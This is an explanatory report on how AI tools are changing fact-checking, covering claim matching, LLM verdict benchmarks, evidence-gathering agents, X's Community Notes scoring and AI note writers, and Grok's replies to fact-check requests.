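AI tools spread quickly among fact-checkers during these lean years. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025, 53.3% of organisations used AI routinely and 27.7% had tested it without adopting it. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research and information gathering (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), producing pictures, video or audio (37.2%), and writing or editing (30.7%).

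Fact-checkers can use claim-detection software for monitoring. It transcribes speech, splits text into sentences and picks out those worth checking. Full Fact, which builds such tools, says its AI lets small teams "work at internet scale". Even old models can sort sentences well. Saju and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo separate statements of fact from opinions, then reviewed 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 48.

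Deciding what to look for is harder. About 60% of the 61,514 fact-checked claims in that dataset were worded as opinions, even though the researchers had kept only claims that a model judged verifiable. A tool that flagged only plainly worded statements of fact would therefore miss most of the claims that professionals had thought worth checking. Detecting more claims also doesn't help fact-checkers settle difficult ones, such as the 2022 rumours about voters being turned away, because it supplies no new evidence.

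### One check, many copies

Claim matching could help more, because one verdict can apply to any number of posts. The software converts each checked claim and each new post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the claims closest to each post. A person or a language model then decides whether the old verdict applies. The table shows this decision for the Crabtree story, using invented posts and an existing fact-check that found "Edward Crabtree" did not disarm the gunman.

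| New post | Relation to the checked claim | Does the verdict apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "A 43-year-old IT worker called Crabtree took the rifle" | Same claim, different words | Yes |
| The same sentence in French | Translation | Yes |
| A screenshot of The Daily's article | Same claim inside an image | Yes |
| "Why won't the media name Crabtree, the hero of Bondi?" | Claim implied, not stated | Yes |
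| "Edward Crabtree does not exist" | Nearly the same words, opposite claim | No |
| "The gunmen had a third accomplice" | Same event, new claim | No |

A tool that matched only words would miss the French post and might label the person who was telling the truth. Matching pictures has a similar problem. Software that recognised the aircraft-carrier video could have shown a checker that it was AI-generated, but the video had come back with a new story that the older verdict did not address.

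Suppose a falsehood has 1,000 copies, and matching software finds 800 of them while wrongly labelling 40 other posts. A checker who labelled only the original would cover 0.1% of the copies, and matching raises that to 80%. Copies posted after the check can be labelled as soon as they appear, before they have spread much. The software makes one wrong label for every 20 right ones, which a platform could reduce by having people review doubtful matches.

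Fact-checkers can also use matching before they start work. Qazi and colleagues removed 60,741 duplicates, a fifth of all the claims they collected. Some may be the same article recorded twice, but others are probably claims that one organisation checked after another already had. A second check in another country can still be worthwhile, since it may have a different audience, but the checker could start from the evidence in the earlier one.

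Fact-checkers can use software to find posts that repeat a claim they have already checked, but only the platform can label those posts. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, fact-checkers there therefore lost the chance to use better matching tools to get more posts labelled on Facebook and Instagram. X attaches existing notes to other posts with the same image or link, but its users write those notes rather than professional fact-checkers.

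### Evidence, drafting and translation

AI can search for documents, transcribe and summarise them, and prepare a first draft, but translation may matter more for reach. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, the share of organisations publishing in more than one language rose from 52.5% in 2024 to 60.6% in 2025. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the rise, but translation was the second most common use of AI tools, and it helps a reader in Dakar who can't use a fact-check in English.

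The obstacles users reported most often were ethical or editorial concerns (54%), cost (48.9%), a lack of reliable tools (44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%). Asked about the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role. The share expecting it to lead fell to 5.8%, from 12.9% a year earlier.

Even good AI assistance would raise output only moderately, because people still have to edit and approve each check. Suppose a check takes ten hours, including two for editing. If AI halved the other eight, the check would take six hours and the same staff could publish two thirds more. At the 2025 rate of 250 checks a day worldwide, that would mean about 420. No such increase had appeared by early 2025. The number of tagged articles fell by 6% while AI adoption was rising, though tighter funding may have hidden a gain.

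### What happens when a model gives the verdict

A much bigger increase would require AI to reach verdicts itself. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked over an 18-year period. For each claim, the models had to match PolitiFact's rating, which was one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

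They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving that rating that the model found. F1 combines the two:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. This matters because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims. In Qazi and colleagues' collection, 91% of the 137,393 claims with a clear verdict were false. A program that always answered "false" would be 91% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.48 because its F1 score for true claims would be 0.

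Without help, AI chatbots scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17. Versions that reasoned at length before answering gained 0.06 on average, though some did slightly worse. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. OpenAI's models often found and cited those articles, while Google's rarely produced relevant citations.

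The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the most relevant ones along with the claim. The best score rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them. But a summary of a fact-check normally includes its conclusion, so the models had little left to judge. The 0.90 mainly measures how well a system can find and read a verdict that a person has already reached, so it is good evidence for claim matching but weak evidence for automated fact-checking.

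The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the line between "False" and "Pants on Fire" is partly subjective, and a model that confuses the two still identifies the claim as untrue. Saju and colleagues cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT correctly classified 72% of more than 12,000 PolitiFact statements. That figure is accuracy, not macro F1, so the two results are not directly comparable, but it suggests that models are better at the broad verdict than at PolitiFact's finer distinctions.

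AI assistants can use fact-checkers' work without helping to fund it. The search-enabled models in the Stanford-led study cited PolitiFact more than any other source. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 62.8% of organisations let AI crawlers copy their sites, but only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company.

### Languages and confidence

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, dating from 2009 to June 2023. The models, now old, were three sizes of Llama-2, two models from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most of the prompts imitated ordinary users by adding "Is this true?" or something similar in the claim's own language. Another prompt told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. Human annotators then sorted the answers into true, false and no clear verdict.

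Larger models were more accurate but gave definite verdicts less often. GPT-4o's definite verdicts were right up to 89% of the time, but it gave them on fewer than 40% of difficult claims. The smallest Llama-2 model gave definite verdicts up to 88% of the time, and about 60% of them were right. If these figures held for the same 100 claims, GPT-4o would get about 36 right and 4 wrong and leave 60 open, while the small model would get about 53 right and 35 wrong. Always answering "false" would have been about as accurate as the small model, because 59% of the test claims were false.

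Saju and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage across 30 languages. GPT-4o reached 73% accuracy but declined to classify 43% of claims, while the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 63% and declined 10%.

A confident wrong answer from a model can do more harm than no answer, because an unanswered claim stays in the fact-checker's queue while a wrong answer can end up in print. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with the least money will use the smallest models, and they found the largest gaps in performance on languages other than English and on claims from poorer regions. Newer small models are far better than Llama-2, so their exact figures no longer apply. Language is still a concern, since more than a third of organisations in the 2025 survey complained of poor support for languages other than English.

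### Agents that gather their own evidence

If AI could find primary evidence as well as a person does, it would no longer need an existing fact-check. Several studies try to measure how close it has come by comparing a model's verdicts when software retrieves the evidence with its verdicts when people select it.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested systems ranging from simple word-counting programs to the two best entries in a 2025 fact-checking competition. Human-selected evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The systems also performed poorly when moved between subjects. The one that did best on biomedical claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 on those claims but only 0.31 on social media posts about the climate.

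On those climate posts, language models became less accurate when the researchers gave them documents that software had retrieved. The two competition entries also did worse than a simple program that judged each post by its wording alone. Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the wording of these posts tends to give away the verdict, so the program's success doesn't show that it could check new claims.

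The best case for AI comes from agents, which plan their own searches, read the results and search again. Chen and colleagues turned AFP's guidelines into a set of written procedures, such as how to judge whether two sources are independent, and let an agent consult whichever ones it needed. They tested it on 491 English claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark, which pairs each claim with a large collection of documents, many of them irrelevant. The agent had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

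| Model | Accuracy without AFP's procedures | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement came from following the procedures while searching, which again suggests that evidence is the bottleneck. GPT-4o-mini with the procedures beat GPT-4o without them and cost about 61% less, so a small organisation may gain more from good instructions than from an expensive model. Models given human-selected evidence have scored more than 81.6% in other studies, so the gap between them and models that search for their own evidence has narrowed to about five points.

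Chen and colleagues also tested agents on the open web with 199 more recent claims, allowing them to read only documents published before each claim appeared. That rule excludes the fact-check itself, and the procedures still improved the results. This is evidence that agents can reach verdicts without copying human fact-checks, though the newer models may have read those fact-checks during training. The AVeriTeC test is also limited because its document collection already included the useful evidence.

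The tools in the open-web test were web and image search, reverse image search and geolocation. An agent with these tools can trace a photograph or find an official statistic, but it can't phone the polling station where a voter says officials turned her away. Fact-checkers do some of their most original work on claims where nobody has published the evidence yet.

An organisation that matched Full Fact's 2025 output of about 643 checks would publish roughly 150 wrong verdicts a year if it let an agent with the best accuracy in the table decide. Some would be mild errors, such as calling a refuted claim unproven. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. Until the error rate is far lower, a checker has to verify every verdict, unless the agent can reliably flag the uncertain ones. An agent that handled only the easy half of the claims and made very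 few mistakes would save more time than one that handled them all and got three in four right.

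## Community notes and the AI systems that now write them

On X, ratings from volunteers rather than professional fact-checkers determine which AI-written corrections readers see. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to Indicator. How much these accounts add to coverage depends on how X uses the ratings to choose which notes to show, and on how many ratings volunteers are willing to give.

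### How a note becomes visible

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the software records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. X could simply count votes, but then any large group with a shared political view could get its own notes published. It uses a bridging algorithm instead, which looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model at its centre, which predicts every rating from five numbers:

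**predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n**

- μ is the average rating across all notes and raters.
- i_u is the generosity of rater u, which is positive for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- i_n is the helpfulness score of note n, the part of its ratings that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.
- f_u is the viewpoint of rater u, which the software works out from that person's past ratings.
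- f_n is the viewpoint of note n on the same scale.

The product f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, which raises the predicted rating. Every hour, the software searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. It has no information about anyone's politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the viewpoint scale on X corresponds closely to the left-right political divide. To become visible, a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some smaller checks that Laprevotte lists.

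Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, and half the raters have a viewpoint of +0.8 and half −0.8. If all of them rate a note helpful, every rating is 1, which is 0.7 more than the raters' habits predict. Viewpoint can't explain the difference, because both sides gave the same rating, so i_n is 0.7 and f_n is 0. Now suppose everyone on the positive side rates another note 1 and everyone on the negative side rates it 0. Then i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.625 predict all of these ratings exactly (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0), and the note fails both tests. It would still fail with ten times as many supporters from the positive side, because the same two values would still fit.

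### Popular notes that stay hidden

The example leaves out a penalty on large values of i_n, which X includes because a handful of ratings is weak evidence. Laprevotte shows that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. For a note with k ratings,

**i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)**

where r is the average amount by which the note's ratings exceed what the model expects from those raters. For the note that everyone liked, r is 0.7. If one rater in five had called it not helpful, and the dissenters came equally from both sides, the average rating would be 0.8 and r would be 0.5.

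| Ratings received | Score if all raters say helpful (r = 0.7) | Score if four in five say helpful (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

A note that ten people have rated, all of them favourably, stays hidden until two more people agree. A note that four in five raters like needs 36 ratings to appear. The penalty also means that "somewhat helpful" ratings can keep a note hidden. Each one counts as 0.5, only 0.2 more than expected from these raters' habits, so it lowers the score of a note that is close to 0.40.

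Laprevotte rebuilt the scoring model and found 529,847 notes that passed its other main tests but had too low an i_n. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had good enough ratings but too few of them. That share applies only to notes that failed this one test, not to all hidden notes, and it is approximate because the rebuilt model reproduces only part of X's decisions. Among the notes with too few ratings that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

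In November 2025, X tried to reduce the problem by adding another scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

### How an AI system earns the right to write

X opened the programme to AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one on 2 September. The fullest description is *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Brad Miller and colleagues on X's Community Notes team. A developer registers an X account for the AI system, with a verified email address and phone number, and connects the system to X through an interface that supplies posts and accepts notes. Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note. The AI system can't rate notes, and the notes it writes go through the same scoring as notes written by people.

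AI writers can't write about any post they like, as people can. They choose from feeds of posts that users have signalled might be misleading, either by requesting a note or by, for instance, asking Grok under the post whether it is true. A post enters the largest feed after a weak signal and moves into smaller ones as signals accumulate. In June 2026 the feeds looked like this:

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post | Share of posts with visible human-written notes that the feed included |
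|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Posts in the small feed probably deserve a note, but they arrive about ten hours late, when most of the sharing is over. Posts reach the largest feed much sooner, a tenth of them within nine minutes, but most don't need a note. X therefore opens the larger feeds only to writers with a good record.

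A new AI writer starts by submitting notes that nobody rates, and X checks the latest 50 before letting it publish notes for rating. At least 95% must have working links, and an automated classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model estimates whether each note addresses the claim and avoids opinion, and it must not give too many of the notes low scores. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those 32 were still active.

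After that, the number of notes an AI system may write each day depends on its hit rate. X calculates this by subtracting the notes rated not helpful from those rated helpful, then dividing by all the notes the writer submitted in a recent period. Suppose 15 of a writer's last 100 notes were rated helpful, three were rated not helpful, and the rest never got a verdict. The hit rate is 12%, which allows 110 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If at least eight of the last ten notes that got a verdict were rated not helpful, the limit drops to two a day.

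AI note writers must meet a higher standard than human writers do. Among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% become visible and raters reject 9.0%. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would let an AI writer publish about five notes a day.

### The Community Writer, step by step

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's team built and released as open-source software. It works through the same interface as outside developers' systems, and it handles each post in five steps:

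1. It prioritises. A small model predicts which posts will end up with a visible note, using the post's text, how people are engaging with it and the author's history with notes. Posts with the best chances go to the front of the queue, and newer posts go ahead of older ones.
2. It drafts. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, search the web and X and write up to three notes each. Either can decline if the post isn't misleading or the evidence is too thin.
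3. It rejects most of its own drafts. One model predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, and another compares the note with 200 recent successes and failures. A further check looks at screenshots of the post and of the cited pages, so that a note claiming a picture is old has to link to a page showing that picture.
4. It submits what is left, and sometimes tries again one and three hours later with a revised note.
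5. It deletes notes that are doing badly. Once a note has three ratings, a model recalculates its chances every minute and withdraws it if they are poor, so that nobody spends more time rating it.

In the 28 days to 29 June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The Community Writer kept 116,649, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those, 946 got a visible note, or about one for every 720 posts supplied.

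### Do AI notes do better than human ones?

Li and Bakker, two MIT researchers, ran the most careful comparison of AI-written and human-written notes. From November 2025 to January 2026 they operated their own AI writer, which used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and to draft it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written ones on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

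X showed 13.1% of the AI-written notes and 18.0% of the human-written ones, but the AI notes were at a disadvantage. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes had less time to collect ratings and received fewer (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes), and the scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

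To allow for this, the researchers compared individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1. Raters in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Left-leaning raters favoured AI notes by nearly the same margin, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. The researchers then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a significant difference. More of the AI notes would have become visible (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

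Li and Bakker also found that when raters criticised a note, they ticked "not needed" in 37% of cases for AI notes and 26% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind of falsehood growing fastest in fact-checkers' samples. It had no tools for reverse image search or watermark detection.

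The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers far more notes with a simpler method. It analyses all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, so AI writing had not made the rating stage meaningfully faster. The institute is a think tank that uses the results to argue against regulating content moderation.

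R Street's human and AI notes were on different posts, which probably explains much of the gap. In Li and Bakker's study, where people and the AI wrote about the same posts, the human success rate was 18.0%, about twice the 8.9% that R Street found for human notes in general. Human notes do much better on posts that many users have flagged and that an AI system has judged worth a note. AI writers succeed partly because they choose such posts, which is a real skill but a different one from writing better notes.

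Miller and colleagues report the largest effect. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the visible ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Across all writers, the 28-day average of visible notes per day rose by 86.0% between 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer started, and 20 September 2026.

The operator conducted this study of its own system, but the notes and ratings are public, so others can check the counts. Indicator's independent figure for May is close. It is less clear that AI writers caused the 86% rise, because the scoring model that X added in November 2025 can publish notes with fewer ratings and may account for part of it.

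A rough check suggests that the AI's contribution is still large. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had no human-written proposal. If nobody would otherwise have written notes for those posts, AI writers added 42 posts with a visible note for every 58 there would have been, a 72% increase. Some people surely saw an AI note already in place and didn't write one, so the true increase is smaller. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed roughly stable at 54,000 to 70,000 a month, which is some evidence that AI notes were not simply replacing them.

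### Writing is cheap, rating is scarce

Before AI writers arrived, the programme was short of both notes and ratings. AI can now write a note whenever a post seems to need one, but people still have to read the post and rate the note, and a note usually needs a few dozen ratings. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to be shown.

An experiment by X shows that AI-drafted notes rarely become visible when they get too little human attention. In February 2026 it introduced "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then rewrites as contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The feedback improved the notes, but only 1.8% became visible, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.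 The median collaborative note had five raters, against 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each rewrite needed mostly new raters. Still, 76.5% of the posts that received collaborative notes had no other note.

The number of human contributors doesn't seem to be growing either. Indicator reported that the number of people who wrote at least one note in a given month fell by 8.4% in 2025. That figure covers writers, not raters, but the two groups overlap because contributors must rate notes well before they can write them.

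With a fixed supply of ratings, the number of visible notes depends on how many ratings it takes to produce each one, including ratings of notes that never become visible. R Street put this at 304 ratings per visible note for AI writers and 908 for people. Over the seven months, contributors gave about 33.6 million ratings, which produced about 40,800 visible notes. At the AI writers' rate, the same ratings would have produced about 110,000, or 2.7 times as many. The real gain would be smaller, because AI writers have already taken many of the easier posts.

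### Getting more notes from the same ratings

Laprevotte proposes a new publishing rule that compares a note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. It uses eight measures, including the number of raters and the strength of support and opposition on each side of the viewpoint scale. A note becomes visible if it does at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight, no rejected note did better, and the result would survive one more strongly negative rating. This removes the penalty for having few ratings, and mild approval can no longer count against a note.

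Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 under this rule. The rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not, so using it alongside X's system would have increased the number of visible notes by 39.2%. Notes that both systems published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner under the rule, so it would improve coverage more than speed.

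To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These contributors found the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the notes that only X published (86.5%) but below X's published notes as a whole (90.8%). About a third of the notes that the rule published early would no longer have qualified two weeks later, when X makes a note's status final. A replay also can't show how people would have rated a note after it became visible.

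The other approach is to use ratings more carefully, as the Community Writer does when it drops weak posts and deletes failing notes. R Street suggests going further and showing raters notes by writers with a good record first. It counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and estimated that 6,193 of them would become visible if people rated them, raising the share of AI notes shown from 18.0% to 37.7%. Rating all 7,040 at the average of 55 ratings per AI note would take about 386,000 ratings, or 1% of those given in the period.

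The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters. People may skip a note because it is dull or unnecessary, and many neglected notes are on posts that few people see. But even half of the projected gain would be well worth 1% of the ratings.

R Street also proposes AI raters, which would give a first opinion with less weight than a person's. This would do more to remove the bottleneck than any other proposal, but it would weaken the reason for trusting the notes, which is that people who disagree with each other approved them. No new person would judge a claim if models trained on past ratings approved notes that other models had written to suit past raters' preferences.

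### Manipulation and contested topics

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, found that small coordinated groups could in principle push up to about a tenth of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold. They report that X has since added countermeasures.

Coordinated raters can also hide good notes. Truong and colleagues simulated a group that rated honestly except on helpful notes with a particular leaning, which it always rejected. When the group reached about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes was published, while other notes were unaffected. X or outside researchers could look for this attack in the public data, because it reduces the number of published notes with that leaning.

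In simulations, Laprevotte's rule made it much harder for a few established accounts to take down a published note, but easier for a few to get a pending note published. A stricter version reduces that weakness but gives up much of the gain in speed and coverage, because any rule that publishes on less evidence makes the evidence easier to fake.

Polarisation is a more common obstacle than manipulation. X holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most raters like them. From September 2025 to March 2026, it showed only 5.7% of human notes on politics. It showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, perhaps because they use more neutral language, but 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts had an accurate proposed note that users never saw.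 It also cites an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in England. The accounts' posts had more than 430 million views, and only one of the 1,060 they published at the height of the riots received a note.

The quota discourages AI writers from taking on contested topics. A writer with a high hit rate may publish ten times as much as one with a middling rate, and the surest way to get a high rate is to choose falsehoods that nobody will defend. The Community Writer's first step also steers it away from contested topics, because it picks posts that are likely to end up with a visible note. Better selection will raise the number of notes, but mostly on claims that people already agree about.

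### One model, fewer sources

SpaceXAI runs Community Notes and develops Grok, and the Community Writer drafts notes with Grok models, so more than half of the corrections that X displays come from one company's model. Grok also answers users' questions, and it repeated the Crabtree story for hours after others had exposed it. If the two versions of Grok share a weakness, a user who doubts a post and asks Grok about it could see the same mistake in both the note and Grok's answer.

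Human raters are the safeguard, and they were the only people involved on 42% of posts with a visible note. They can reject a bad note, but they can't supply one that Grok didn't write. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a visible note had only human proposals, and posts like these would go without notes if human writers gave up because AI usually proposes one first. Miller and colleagues say that people's notes often do best on fast-moving topics and those that need nuance.

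Outside operators reduce the dependence only a little. Li and Bakker's writer also used Grok to gather evidence, and R Street points out that the people behind most AI accounts are unknown. If one of these operators stopped or began slanting its notes, readers could not easily tell. X could reduce the risk by limiting the share of notes any single model writes, although that would mean fewer notes in the short run.

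AI notes also rely heavily on other people's reporting. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%. Human notes cited them in 1.6% and 0.7% of cases, and linked most often to other posts on X. The AI's sources were more reliable on average, but they include professional fact-checkers, a shrinking group. When a falsehood is new and no reporter has looked into it, the AI has no good source to cite. People have also started citing the AI, and 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's answers.

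### Meta's version

Meta built its notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads on X's published algorithm, but it accepts no AI note writers. Contributors may use AI to help draft a note, but a person has to submit it and counts as its author. Meta tells people when a note appears on a post they had already reposted or commented on, so some of those who saw the falsehood also see the correction. Unlike a fact-check label, a note doesn't lead Meta to show the post to fewer people.

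Writers often say that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes. Laprevotte cites the Oversight Board for this figure, and the Board in March 2026 cited a September 2025 update by Meta. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reports that at the time of the update, contributors had written more than 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them, or roughly 900. By the end of that month, Meta had published more than 2,000.

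The 6% figure therefore describes the first months of a trial in the United States and was out of date within weeks. It is not far below the 8.9% for human notes on X, and nobody outside Meta knows the current rate. Laprevotte also writes that Meta found its system too slow and too open to manipulation to expand, but those doubts came from the Board, and Meta has since begun its Latin American test.

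If only people continue to write Meta's notes, the notes will probably grow in number more slowly than X's, but they won't flood raters with proposals. They could also show whether notes written without AI hold up better on contested topics.

### Whether coverage is rising

From 10 November 2025 to 30 August 2026, X published 91,670 notes, or about 310 a day. That is more than the roughly 250 tagged fact-checks a day that professionals published worldwide in early 2025, although a note is only a sentence or two. These counts don't show that coverage has improved, because the number of falsehoods may have grown too.

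If notes increase by a factor of 1.86 and misleading posts by a factor of g, the share of misleading posts with a note changes by a factor of 1.86 / g. That share rises only if misleading posts grow by less than 86%. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 misleading posts had a note before AI writers arrived, 186 of every 1,000 would have one afterward if the number of misleading posts stayed the same.

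| Growth in misleading posts | Misleading posts | Posts with a note | Coverage | Posts without a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 900 |
| None | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6% | 814 |
| 8.6% | 1,086 | 186 | 17.1% | 900 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 186 | 12.4% | 1,314 |
| 86% | 1,860 | 186 | 10.0% | 1,674 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 186 | 9.3% | 1,814 |

Nobody has counted the misleading posts on X, so their growth is unknown, but it is possible to calculate how large AI's share would have to be for notes to fall behind. Suppose AI-made posts were 10% of misleading posts in September 2025 and the number of ordinary falsehoods has stayed the same. For the total to grow by 86%, AI-made posts would have to rise from 100 to 960 for every 1,000 misleading posts there were in September 2025, which would make them 52% of the current total. In fact-checkers' 2026 samples, the share was between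 a quarter and a third.

On that evidence, coverage on X has probably risen. The conclusion is weak, because fact-checkers may miss much of the AI-made material, and AI can also help people spread ordinary falsehoods. The estimate also leaves out copies that X automatically attaches existing notes to.

The number of misleading posts without a note is a harder test. In the example, that number falls only if misleading posts grow by less than 8.6%, because the 86 extra notes are few compared with the 900 posts that had none.

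## Chatbots that check a claim on request

Most misleading posts on X never get a visible note, but any user who doubts one can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Grok then replies publicly with a verdict. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a bot on X that works the same way. Neither bot has to wait for a fact-checker to choose the claim or for raters to agree.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collects the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. Its latest version includes 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). That is more than 6,000 a day, about twenty times the number of notes that X now makes visible each day.

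### Fast answers to late questions

Wack and Warren found that Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply in January and February 2026. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) reported a reply time of 2.68 minutes for the spring of 2025. Notes that become visible typically take 14 to 18 hours to appear.

But Grok can't answer until somebody asks. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 169,137 exchanges, requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after the post appeared. On the spread curve used earlier, about 45% of a typical post's reposts are still to come at that point, compared with about 20% when a note arrives after 16 hours. A chatbot's check can therefore affect more of a post's spread than a note can, but people's slowness to ask limits this advantage, and faster software won't make them ask sooner.

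Users still usually ask Grok about a post before a note appears on it. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5.7% of the posts that eventually got a visible note had one showing before a user first asked Grok.

### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3, the model they tested, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so even an excellent checker would often disagree with one of them, and Grok's disagreements can't all be mistakes.

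A simplified calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, and that checkers make their mistakes independently. Two checkers who are each right with probability *a* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

**a² + (1 − a)² = 0.593**

which gives an *a* of about 72%. A bot that agrees with such checkers 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. Real verdicts include "partly true" and "unproven", and people tend to make the same mistakes, so the exact numbers mean little. But they suggest a small gap between Grok-3 and one professional working alone, and a large gap between either of them and the truth.

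This result calls for caution. An earlier version of the study used 100 posts and found that the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). With samples this small, each figure could easily be off by several points. Published fact-checks also go through an editor, so they should be more reliable than one hired checker's rating.

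Professional fact-checkers do make mistakes, though. Caulfield's *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* discusses a case in which PolitiFact marked down Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, for saying that physics is traditionally the first award at the Nobel ceremony. Caulfield argues that Grokipedia's statement was not a hallucination.

For corrections, the most serious error is a bot calling a false post true. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the first version of Renault and colleagues' study that Grok and Perplexity did this with 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. When both rated the same post, the two gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. The answer can also depend on how the question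 is worded. The Quint describes an Indian post that both bots endorsed, but Perplexity gave a different answer when another user rephrased the question.

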